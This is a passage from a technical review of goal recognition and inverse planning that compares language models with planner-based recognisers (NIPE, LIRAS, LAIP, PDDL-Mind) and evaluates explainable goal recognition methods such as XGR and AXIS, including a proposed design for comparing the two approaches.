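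GPT-5.4's reasoning was better but still unreliable. In one problem with every action visible, it described a final stack of ten blocks that was entirely wrong. In another, with 30% of the actions visible, it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, but then chose a wrong goal.

The mismatch is unsurprising for GPT-4o, because the explanation comes after the scores and so can't have produced them. A high score for naming the right goal would not reveal any of these errors, and a reader who saw only the explanation could easily believe it.

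The language models' answers also depended on the order in which the candidate goals were listed. All the models gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. Reordering the candidates does not change a landmark count.

### When the language model writes the planning model

Inverse planning needs a model of the environment, which an expert normally has to write. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write it instead.

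Their test was a written version of the gem maze. Alice, a game-show contestant, wants a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and some trophies are behind locked doors. NIPE works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, with two or three worked examples to guide it. A rule about keys becomes a PDDL action, a sentence about where things are becomes a condition on the map, and a sentence about Alice becomes an observed action.
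2. A program discards code that doesn't run and draws a map that meets all the conditions.
3. A planner finds the cheapest way to each trophy, and inverse planning computes the posterior. The prior favours trophies that are closer to Alice.

In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. Bronze has the lowest prior probability because it is farthest away, but Alice would have stopped a step earlier if she wanted silver and gone east if she wanted gold. NIPE and people chose bronze, while GPT-4, asked directly, chose silver.

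Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-4 did well when the keys followed familiar rules. Its correlation dropped to nearly zero when only a key of a different colour could open a door, which suggests that it often failed to apply the unusual rule. In NIPE, that rule is part of the code, so the planner always applies it.

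The comparison favours NIPE in one respect, because GPT-4 had to answer without reasoning step by step and without the worked examples that GPT-3.5 received. Ying and colleagues leave step-by-step prompting to future work.

### Does the inference engine still help?

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) answers part of that question by comparing a successor to NIPE with a reasoning model. The successor, LIRAS, works from pictures as well as text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model, writes the PDDL actions and a description of the agent, including what the agent can see, then reads each picture one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS, the particle-based method for agents with limited planning, infers the agent's goals, beliefs or preferences.

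The researchers also ran LIRAS without this inference engine. Gemini still produced the symbolic description, but then had to answer the question from it directly. The table gives each method's correlation with people's judgements:

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone | LIRAS without the engine | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: what a student believes | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
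| Food trucks: what the student wants | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of each package | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: effort of crossing each terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gems: keys for doors of another colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
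| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Gemini did much better with the engine. Without it, Gemini's inferences on the food-truck and astronaut tasks had little relation to people's, even when it was given a symbolic description of the scene. Poor visual perception can't fully explain this, because the full version of LIRAS used the same kind of description.

However, o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored higher than LIRAS in three of the nine rows, although the paper's abstract states that LIRAS captures human judgements better than state-of-the-art models in all domains. Those leads are well within the margin of error, as are most of LIRAS's leads on the gem tasks. LIRAS did clearly better on the food trucks and on the value of the astronaut's packages, where the questions are about beliefs and preferences. On the gem tasks, where the questions are about goals,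 o3 scored about as well as LIRAS in four of the five versions.

In the fifth version, which makes keys reusable, o3's ratings changed in the opposite way from people's. In one maze, the agent heads for a key on the right, although other keys of the same colour are closer on the left. If each key works only once, this suggests that the agent wants gem B, because the keys on the left would be more convenient for the other gems, and people favoured B. If a key can open several doors, the one on the right also leads to gem A, so people rated A and B almost equally. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way as people. But o3 rated A and B as similarly likely when keys worked only once, and favoured B when they were reusable.

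o3 did not receive the symbolic description that Gemini had produced and had to interpret the pictures itself, so some of its errors may be errors of perception. The experiment shows that an inference engine compensates for a weak language model, but leaves open how much it would add to a strong one that was given the exact location of everything.

NIPE and LIRAS also have a limitation that the recognisers in earlier sections mostly don't share. Their scores measure agreement with people, and the tests provide no true goal to check against. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found with the word "chump", a method can resemble people by making the same mistakes. A correlation of 0.93 is therefore good evidence for a theory of how people infer goals, but only indirect evidence that a recogniser would be right.

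### When the language model predicts the actions

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes LAIP, a system with no planner or PDDL model. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants and estimates how likely each possible action would be if each hypothesis were true. After the agent acts, LAIP uses these estimates as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

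In the first experiment, someone chooses between a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. They can see the Chinese restaurant from the start, but walk past it to a room where they can see the Japanese one. They find it closed, turn back and eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, each with a prior of 5%. LAIP raised the correct one to 48.4%. Asked for the posterior directly, GPT-4o gave that hypothesis 1.2%, below its prior. Running all of LAIP's steps in a single prompt gave 11.9%. ReAct and Reflexion, two established prompting methods that let a model reason and revise its answer, gave 3.7% and 0.3%, and raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food. Both put too much weight on the final choice and too little on the detour.

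If the Japanese restaurant is open and the person turns back anyway, the same walk is no longer evidence of a preference for Japanese food. LAIP reduced the probability of that hypothesis to 0.3% and gave a total of 41.8% to three hypotheses that describe a random, weak or changeable preference. Direct prompting gave those three a total of 12.6%, slightly less than their combined prior of 15%.

A second experiment used ten different walks and seven language models, and compared the models' answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. LAIP's answers correlated with the exact ones for all seven models, and the correlation reached 0.94 with GPT-4o. Neither direct prompting nor a general instruction to think step by step produced a significant correlation for any model.

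Gelpí and colleagues also tried letting the language model do the final calculation. This made no difference for GPT-4o, but two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse. GPT-4o could therefore handle the arithmetic but needed to consider each hypothesis separately, which LAIP ensures by using a separate prompt for each one. These prompts also require much more computation, which may account for part of LAIP's gain, as with GPT-OSS.

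LAIP can also work without a fixed list of actions. In a third experiment, GPT-4o observed a simulated colleague choosing meals on four occasions. Illness or a lack of options dictated three of the choices. GPT-4o generated its own hypotheses and, each time, six actions that the colleague might take. A program then measured how similar the real action was to each of the six. LAIP gave two of the colleague's true preferences a combined probability of 37.1%, compared with 4.7% for direct prompting, which mostly inferred a liking for plain food. This was a single scenario, but a planner-based recogniser could not have attempted it unless someone had first written a model of the meal choices.

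The drawback is that nothing checks the language model's estimates. A planner derives an action's likelihood from the costs of actual plans. If LAIP's language model misjudges which way an efficient agent would turn, the error carries over into the posterior through Bayes' rule.

### When a program keeps track of the facts

Some tests of these combinations do have right answers. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about people looking for things in an apartment, and 300 of them are about goals. Gelpí and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 34.0% of the goal questions correctly by itself and 67.5% with LAIP, while people answered 74.0%. LAIP raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 80.4% on questions about someone whose belief has just changed, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% on questions about someone with a false belief.

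GPT-4's score of 2.7% on multiple-choice questions is far below chance, so its errors were systematic. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, suspect that language models often fail to keep track of the facts before they get to inferring the person's goal. Their system, PDDL-Mind, therefore uses a program to track the facts and leaves the inference to the language model.

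The researchers wrote a PDDL model with seven actions, such as opening a container or grabbing an object. A language model translates the story into these actions. A program then executes them, skips any whose preconditions aren't met and records the state after each step, including what the person has seen. The language model answers the question from this record. On the goal questions, the percentages correct were:

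| Language model | Step-by-step prompting | PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 42.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 89.0 |

Translating the story into actions accounts for part of the gain. Over all 600 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 77.4% with the translated actions alone, and to 88.3% when the program also supplied the states. When GPT-4o also had to write the PDDL model, its accuracy was only 74.9%.

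This seems to contradict the LIRAS experiment, in which Gemini received a symbolic description and still failed. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but the tasks also differ. Remembering which cupboards someone in an apartment has opened and what was inside often helps most in working out what they are looking for. In the gem maze, the observer also has to compare routes, which is a planning problem. LIRAS also had to match people's graded judgements, whereas PDDL-Mind only had to choose the right option.

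A model can keep track of the facts and still draw the wrong inference from them. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes on this benchmark and a similar one, and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record. In one, Karen opens the microwave, sees a packet of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips. Inverse planning would have led to the opposite conclusion, since someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

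### Planners as teachers

Two newer systems use the language model for more of the inference. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build something without knowing the person's design. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second prompt compares these predictions with what the person has done. This method keeps the structure of inverse planning but infers the design without a planner.

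*MindZero* (2026) uses a planner to train a language model to recognise goals. In its grid-world test, a person picks up one coloured block and carries it towards another, and the model has to infer from part of the movement which two blocks the person wants to join. During training, the model proposes goals and the planner estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each one, so nobody has to label the examples. Because the language model learns from this planner-based recogniser, it can also learn any mistaken assumptions about how people act that are built into the recogniser.

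## Can an inferred goal serve as an explanation?

Someone who asks "why?" about an agent may want to know what it is trying to do, why it took one action rather than another, or why the observer believes it has a particular goal. A recogniser's output directly answers only the first of these questions.

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, illustrate the difference with a grid of 45 numbered cells, nine to a row. An agent that may be heading for goal 1, 2 or 3 starts at the left end of the middle row and moves right. Its first four moves fit all three goals equally well. At cell 23 an agent heading for goal 1 would turn up, but this one moves right again, to cell 24. An extended version of the paper, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), reports the probabilities that a planner-based recogniser called Mirroring assigns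 after this move: 36% each for goals 2 and 3, and 27% for goal 1.

| Question about the move from cell 23 to 24 | Possible answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent trying to do? | Reach goal 2 or 3, or less probably goal 1 | Posterior |
| Why did it move right and not up? | It was left of column 8 and the next cell was free | Decision path |
| Why do you believe it wants goal 2 or 3? | An agent heading for goal 1 would have moved up | Weight of evidence |

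The decision path here is invented. It explains only what in the situation led the agent to move right. Someone who asks "why did it move right?" may instead want to know what the move was for.

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain actions they consider intentional mainly by the agent's reasons, meaning its beliefs, desires and values, and explain unintentional behaviour by causes such as habit. Alshehri and colleagues cite evidence that people expect the same kind of explanation from machines. A goal is therefore a suitable kind of explanation, but "it wants goal 2" doesn't show how moving right helps the agent reach that goal. Showing this requires a plan.

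### How strongly does an action favour a goal?

Alshehri and colleagues wrote a program that answers the question about belief. It is called eXplainable Goal Recognition (XGR), works with any recogniser that returns a posterior, and picks out the observed actions that best justify the result. It uses the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly an observation $o$ favours a goal $g$ over another goal $g'$:

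$$\text{woe}(g/g' : o) = \log \frac{P(o \mid g)}{P(o \mid g')}$$

The weight is zero if the action is equally likely under both goals, and negative if it favours $g'$. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between the two goals by exactly its weight:

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid o)}{P(g' \mid o)} = \log \frac{P(g)}{P(g')} + \text{woe}(g/g' : o)$$

Suppose an agent is heading for A or B, which are equally probable at the start, and makes three moves:

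| Move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if it is B | Weight for A over B | Running total | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2: up | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 3: up | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 89% |

The second move is the best evidence for A. It multiplies the odds by four, while the third only doubles them.

XGR turns such numbers into answers as follows:

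1. It divides the candidates into predicted goals, which the recogniser ranks top, and alternatives.
2. It scores each action for every pair of a predicted goal and an alternative.
3. For "why A?", it cites the action with the highest score.
4. For "why not B?", it cites the action with the lowest score. It then runs a planner from the state just before that action to find out what an agent heading for B would have done instead.

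On the grid, the agent continues to cell 26 and then moves up to cell 17, which makes goal 2 the most likely goal. XGR's explanation for goal 2 is this last move. Its explanation for why the goal is not goal 1 is the move from cell 23 to cell 24, since for goal 1 the agent would have gone up to cell 14 instead. Its explanation for why the goal is not goal 3 is again the last move, since for goal 3 the agent would have gone right to cell 27.

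These are sensible answers, but the scores behind them are not quite weights of evidence. XGR scores the $i$-th action by

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid O_i)}{P(g' \mid O_i)}$$

where $O_i$ contains every action up to and including that one. This is the running total in the table above. Alshehri and colleagues arrive at it by assuming equal priors, which removes the prior from the equation. The assumption is correct for the first action. By the time of a later one, the earlier actions have already shifted the odds, and the score should leave their contribution out.

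In the example with A and B, XGR would therefore select the third move to answer "why A?", although the second is stronger evidence. On the grid, its scores for goal 2 over goal 1 are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85 for the last four moves. Subtracting the previous score from each gives weights of 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16, so the first move past the turning was the strongest evidence against goal 1.

If evidence is scored as a running total and keeps favouring the same goal, the latest action becomes the answer to "why?" and the earliest relevant action the answer to "why not?". In one worked example from a puzzle game, XGR ranks the actions for "why?" in reverse order, from the eighth back to the second.

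Two later methods partly address this. Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, compare each goal with all the others together. They cite the action after which a goal's score fell most as evidence against it, rather than the action with the lowest score, which may just be the latest one. They still use the highest total for supporting evidence. da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, measure how much each observation changed a goal's probability and give earlier observations less weight.

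### Do these explanations help people?

XGR's explanations cite single actions because people's explanations often do. Alshehri and colleagues collected 828 usable explanations from 36 people who watched clips of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to storage places, and guessed where the player was taking the boxes. They also analysed 132 predictions by commentators on the strategy game StarCraft. People often pointed to one decisive action, such as the player stepping above a box to push it down. They referred even more often to the player's future actions, which XGR's answers to "why?" leave out.

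The test of XGR on eight recognition benchmarks (182 problems) measured only computing time. XGR added between 1.5% and 45% to the recogniser's computing time, and at least 70% of that increase was spent planning what the agent would have done instead.

To test whether XGR chose the same actions as people, the researchers had three graduate students mark the most important actions in 15 Sokoban scenarios. XGR agreed fully with the majority in 11 scenarios for "why?" questions and 14 for "why not?" questions. In one disagreement, XGR cited the player's eighth and latest move, while the students chose the seventh and the second. The second move had taken the player away from both alternative goals. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students had confused the two questions, and all three students preferred XGR's answers when they later saw both versions. But an early move that rules out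 the alternatives can be excellent evidence for the remaining goal, even though a running total ranks it near the bottom.

The second Sokoban study tested whether explanations help people predict the player's goal. According to the extended paper, it had 65 valid participants, of whom 32 saw the recogniser's output with XGR's explanations and 33 saw the output alone. (The total is 60 in the preprint of the 2023 paper and 40 in the published abstract.) Participants who saw explanations predicted the goal better (p = 0.03). They also rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer, but their ratings of its predictability and their confidence in it were not significantly higher. The study didn't test any other kind of explanation, so it can't show that weight of evidence was what helped. People could also have scored better by accepting the recogniser's answer more readily, if the recogniser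 was usually right.

The illegal-fishing study was larger and had better controls. Its 280 participants looked at eight scenarios in which a vessel was heading for one of three ports. They judged where it was going and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked without the recogniser, a second saw its output, a third also saw the decisive actions, and a fourth saw those as well as what the vessel would have done with a different goal.

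The group with the full explanation was more accurate about the vessel's destination than the group with the output alone (p < 0.001). However, seeing the output alone made people less accurate than having no recogniser at all (p = 0.002). The full explanation's advantage over no recogniser was not significant (p = 0.1), so it may have done little more than offset the loss of accuracy caused by the output alone. Explanations made no significant difference to decisions about the coast guard (p = 0.98), and people who received them took longer.

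When the explanation showed only the decisive actions, participants accepted more of the recogniser's wrong predictions than when they saw the bare output. Adding what the vessel would otherwise have done led them to accept fewer wrong predictions and made them less likely to reject correct ones.

Alshehri and colleagues report p-values and test statistics for all these comparisons, but no effect sizes. The effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.20 in the paper are assumptions they used to decide how many people to recruit.

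The 2025 version lists evidence for and against each goal instead of making a prediction. Alshehri and colleagues tested it on 275 people, with a recogniser that was wrong half the time. On the vessel's destination, it did better than the earlier explanations that included probabilities in only one of six scenarios. It did better than the same explanations without probabilities in three scenarios and worse in the other three. People who used it accepted fewer wrong predictions but rejected more correct ones.

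People can also see a flaw in a prediction and still accept the prediction. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues gave 141 participants a record of several planetary rovers' actions and asked them to rate how likely each of six missions was. Some participants saw a critique that checked the recogniser's answer against the missions' requirements. In one scenario, the recogniser favoured missions 2 and 6. According to the critique, a rover's latest move was no use for either, while every action so far was useful for missions 1 and 4.

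When the recogniser was right, critiques raised the average rating of the correct missions from 5.09 to 5.56 on a seven-point scale. When it was wrong, the average stayed at 4.23, although people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the critiques. As in the 29-person study of decision paths, preference was a poor indicator of whether an explanation helped.

### The recogniser's belief and the agent's choice

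Even a perfect version of XGR would explain the recogniser's inference, not the agent's behaviour. Alshehri and colleagues describe their aim in these terms, but a reader who asks "why goal 2?" and is told "because it moved up" could easily mistake this for the agent's reason. The recogniser infers goal 2 from the move, but if the inference is right, the agent moved up because it had that goal.

On the grid, an action's weight can differ from its importance to reaching the goal. The agent's first four moves have zero weight because they fit all three goals, so XGR offers no explanation for them. Yet they cover almost half the distance to goal 2, and the agent needed them as much as any others. The weights also depend on the list of candidate goals. If goal 2 were the only candidate, every action would have zero weight, although the agent would have done the same things for the same reasons.

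Defenders of recognisers can reply that a recogniser can supply a plan as well as a goal. Together, the two show what an action was for. Goal 2 is in cell 8, two moves above cell 26. Going up brought the agent one move closer, while going right would have put it on a route of four moves. "It went up to reach goal 2, and going right would have added two moves" explains the agent's choice and compares it with an alternative. This explanation also covers the early moves, since each brought the agent closer. With a plan library, the recogniser can also identify intermediate purposes, as in the space-station example.

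This reply works best when one action is clearly better than the others. On an open grid, the agent can choose among 36 shortest routes from the start to goal 2. It could have gone up first and then right, and its goal doesn't explain why it didn't. A habit or a preference for straight lines might explain the choice, but neither would appear in the plan.

The plan also comes from the planner rather than from the agent. It shows why an efficient agent with that goal would move up, but this agent may have moved up for another reason, or may not have the goal at all. XGR's answers about what the agent would have done have the same limit. "It would have moved up if it wanted goal 1" is true of an agent that takes the planner's route, but nobody has checked whether it is true of this agent.

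A goal that stays the same can't by itself explain why behaviour changes. A car may be heading for the same exit throughout its journey but change lanes only once. The car's destination and the other cars' movements together explain the lane change.

### Simulating what would have happened

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two parts. In its example, a self-driving car changes lanes after another car cuts in and slows down. A passenger asks why, and the paper's program, CEMA, replies that the car changed lanes to reach the goal sooner. The passenger then asks why changing lanes was faster, and CEMA replies that the other car is slower and is braking.

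CEMA finds these answers by simulation:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates many ways in which the traffic could have continued. The car changes lanes in some of them and stays put in others.
3. To find out what the lane change was for, it compares the car's average rewards, such as a shorter journey or no collision, between the two groups. The largest difference is the answer.
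4. To find out what led to the lane change, it trains a simple classifier to predict from the other cars' behaviour whether the car will change lanes. The features that matter most to the classifier are the answer.

The causes CEMA chose agreed with experts' explanations, and participants in a user study rated its explanations at least as highly as ones that other people had written. But CEMA already has the car's own goal and rewards. Only the other vehicles' goals are hidden, and a goal recogniser could help predict what those vehicles will do.

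*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* describes a later system, AXIS, in which a language model can add or remove a vehicle in the simulation, change how one behaves, or look up what one was doing at a given time. To explain why a car moved into the left lane, the model might remove the vehicle that was merging from the side. If the car then stays in its lane, the merging vehicle was probably the cause. The model can repeat this process for up to ten rounds.

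Gyevnár, Lucas, Albrecht and Cohen tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, was the judge. It compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options each. The table shows the results for the language model alone, followed by those with AXIS:

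| Language model | Correctness | Goal identified (%) | Next action identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

With no explanation, the judge identified 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions. Explanations from a language model alone were therefore little or no help in identifying goals. AXIS improved on them for four of the five models, but the standard errors are about ten percentage points, so no single gain is convincing.

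The comparison of correctness scores also gives AXIS an advantage. AXIS produced an explanation after each round, and the researchers reported the one the judge rated best for correctness and general quality. The language model alone had only one attempt. Picking the best of about five attempts would probably raise the score even if the simulations didn't help.

AXIS never infers a goal to produce its explanation, so the goal scores measure only what the judge could work out from the text. Its advantage over a recogniser is that it can get the alternatives from the agent itself. If the simulator runs the agent's own policy, removing a vehicle shows what this agent would have done, whereas XGR's planner shows only what an efficient agent would have done. In the rescue scene, the same kind of test would identify the engineer that walks in a fixed pattern, because that engineer would take the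 same route with all the rubble gone. But someone must be able to rerun the agent in a changed world, which goal recognition doesn't require.

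## Why compare language-model explanations with a recogniser, and how?

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 readable states and actions, and it produced a claim about what the engineer or medic was trying to do. A recogniser could use the same states and actions to assign a probability to each possible goal. If it identifies the right destination as often as GPT-4 does, then GPT-4 has supplied the wording of the explanation but has not improved the inference.

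The rescue scene suits such a comparison because its agents are scripted, so the right answers are known. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for explanations. The closest test is by Gusmão and colleagues, who gave language models and a landmark recogniser the same candidate goals. They scored which goals each method chose, but discussed the explanations only through examples.

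### Which room next?

Inferring an agent's next destination is ordinary goal recognition. Zhang and colleagues' appendix prints a suitable case, which they used as a worked example in the state-action and bare prompts. This is the northern part of the map:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | unexplored | unexplored | | |
| **Row 1** | unexplored | rubble | | |
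| **Row 2** | | | engineer | medic |

The engineer moves north, from room (2, 2) to room (2, 1). That move is on a shortest route to the rubble and to each of the three unexplored rooms, so it isn't evidence for one destination over another.

Suppose the engineer then moves north again, to (2, 0). Masters and Sardina's simpler formula compares the shortest route to each room with the shortest route that includes both moves. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, it gives:

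| Destination | Shortest route | Including both moves | Extra cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), unexplored | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| (0, 0), unexplored | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| (0, 1), unexplored | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| (1, 1), rubble | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10% |

The recogniser now gives a 90% probability that the engineer is heading for an unexplored room. But equal priors had already put this at 75%, because three of the four candidates are unexplored rooms. If the rubble instead starts at 50% and the unexplored rooms share the other half, the probability of an unexplored room after the same two moves is only 76%. Anyone using a recogniser as a baseline has to report these priors and choose them before seeing the results.

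The appendix labels the printed example as Search, but the accompanying explanation describes the engineer as "likely following a strategy of moving towards the closest rubble". A Search engineer would not go after rubble with three rooms still unexplored. Either the label is wrong, or GPT-4 learned from the prompt to interpret searching as rescuing, which could have contributed to its score of zero on ambiguous Search states with the state-action prompt. The human expert who wrote the explanation did not know which behaviour had produced the move, and a recogniser would have returned a four-way tie.

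### Search or Rescue?

A list of final goals can't distinguish the two main behaviours, Search and Rescue, because both aim to explore every room, remove all the rubble and rescue every victim. They differ only in the order of the work. The candidates therefore have to be plans or policies, and the recogniser has to estimate how likely each policy would be to produce the observed actions, as GRAQL does.

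Here is an example with invented numbers. The engineer first makes a move that is equally likely under both policies. It then enters a room with rubble in it and leaves without clearing it, although other rooms are still unexplored. Suppose a Search engineer does this 90% of the time and a Rescue engineer 10% of the time, since either may occasionally depart from its script. If the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives

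$$P(\text{Search} \mid O) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

An observer who began 95% sure of Rescue would instead get

$$P(\text{Search} \mid O) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

This second observer resembles GPT-4, with its default assumption of rescue. The probability of Search develops as follows:

| Observation | Equal priors | 95% on Rescue |
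|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous move | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Passes rubble | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Passes rubble again | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Both observers interpret the evidence the same way, and the second is wrong for longer only because of its prior. The comparison can test whether a language model behaves like the second observer. If its probability for Search rises at roughly this rate as the record grows, it has a strong default but updates properly. If the probability stays near 0.05, it is ignoring the evidence. A single accuracy score would not distinguish these two cases.

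The third behaviour, Fixed, complicates the inference because a Fixed engineer ignores everything, so it also walks past rubble. Suppose it always does so, and all three policies start with a probability of one third. After the engineer passes rubble once, the probabilities are 45% for Search, 5% for Rescue and 50% for Fixed. The observer needs different evidence to separate Search from Fixed, such as the engineer going back into explored rooms when an unexplored one is next door.

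Some parts of a run don't show whether an engineer is Search or Rescue. Once every room has been explored, a Search engineer starts clearing rubble, just as a Rescue engineer would. If a test shows only these late moves, the best possible answer is an even split between Search and Rescue.

### What the recogniser needs to be given

GPT-4 received a model of the environment as well as the record, because its prompt described the environment in English. A recogniser's need for such a model is therefore little reason to reject it as a baseline. A researcher could translate the English description into PDDL with three kinds of action: moving, clearing rubble and rescuing a victim. Moving into a room would also mark it as explored.

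The planner has no information about what an unexplored room contains, so it should plan only as far as the next destination and replan after each discovery. The language model should receive both the PDDL and English versions so that the comparison is fair.

A recogniser also needs a list of candidates. For destinations, a program can generate the list from the current state by taking every unexplored room and every known victim and piece of rubble. Behaviours are harder to list because somebody has to think of them. GPT-4 also had help with this from the worked examples in its prompt. In the main comparison, both methods should get the same written list and descriptions.

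In a further round, the language model could explain the agent without the list, and the recogniser would score candidates that a language model had proposed. *AutoToM* (2025) similarly uses a language model to suggest a small set of hypotheses and Bayesian inference to score them, but its probabilities also come from the language model. For this baseline, they should come from a planner or from explicit policies.

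Adding a candidate that picks any available action at random would also help. If this candidate ends up with the highest probability, none of the listed behaviours fits well.

The scripts create another difficulty. If the recogniser's policies for Search and Rescue are copies of the code that controls the agents, the recogniser has an unusually good model of them. Its score then shows the most that anyone could infer from the record, much like the exact Bayesian calculation with which Gelpí and colleagues compared their language models. That upper limit is useful, but a fair comparison would use policies that somebody wrote from the English descriptions without seeing the code.

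### One run or many?

The decision tree learns from many runs of the agent, whereas a recogniser normally observes only part of one run. In ambiguous Search states, the current state and action alone could not have identified the behaviour. GPT-4 succeeded there with the path prompt, probably because the tree supplied information from other runs.

A recogniser can also use other runs. In the invented example, if the engineer passed rubble once on an earlier run, the probability of Search starts the next run at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and an ambiguous move leaves it there. Like the decision tree, this assumes that the engineer keeps the same policy between runs.

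The comparison therefore needs two conditions. In the first, every method gets the same part of a single run, which is too little to train a useful tree. In the second, every method gets the same collection of earlier runs. The tree is trained on them, the recogniser uses them to update its prior, and the language model gets as many as fit in its prompt. If the tree's training also queries the agent in new states, as DAgger does, the other methods should also get the agent's responses.

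### Who writes the sentences?

A template can turn a recogniser's output into sentences. For the engineer that moved north twice, it might produce: "The engineer is probably heading for an unexplored room, most likely (1, 0) or (0, 0). If it wanted the rubble in (1, 1), it would have turned west." The second sentence is the kind of "why not?" answer that Alshehri and colleagues generate using weight of evidence.

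A template that names one or two destinations would be a much stronger baseline than the one Zhang and colleagues tested, which listed every test in the decision path.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about wording. In the study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, not all of which could fit. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to score as many as possible. A conventional program worked out which goals conflicted. One group chose questions from a menu and got answers from templates. The other could type questions freely, and GPT-4.1 mini translated them for the program and put its answers into words.

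| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Minutes taken | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The differences in score were not significant, but people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. The study doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the language-model group also had suggested questions, which made up 62% of those they asked, and a single question could trigger many queries to the program. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the language model summarised the program's answers correctly, which it would have to do to describe a recogniser's output.

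### The comparison

These considerations suggest the following set of explanations, all for the same actions:

| Explanation | What infers the goal | What writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Recogniser with template | Recogniser | Template |
| Recogniser with language model | Recogniser | Language model |
| Language model with the candidate list | Language model | Language model |
| Language model with list and decision path | Language model, helped by the tree | Language model |

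Comparing the template with the language model's description of the same recogniser output would show what better wording adds. Comparing that description with the explanation the model writes when given the list of candidates would show which method infers better, since the same model writes both texts. Adding the decision path to the model's input would show whether the tree still helps a model that already knows the candidates. The model should be current and should reason before answering. A program should check that the model's description names the same goal as the recogniser's output.

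To test explanations of goal and strategy, each method should give a probability for every destination and every behaviour. The test also needs more cases than Zhang and colleagues' 20 per cell, since 18 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 68% to 99%. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 200 cases per method. A program can easily grade that many if the answers come from a fixed list.

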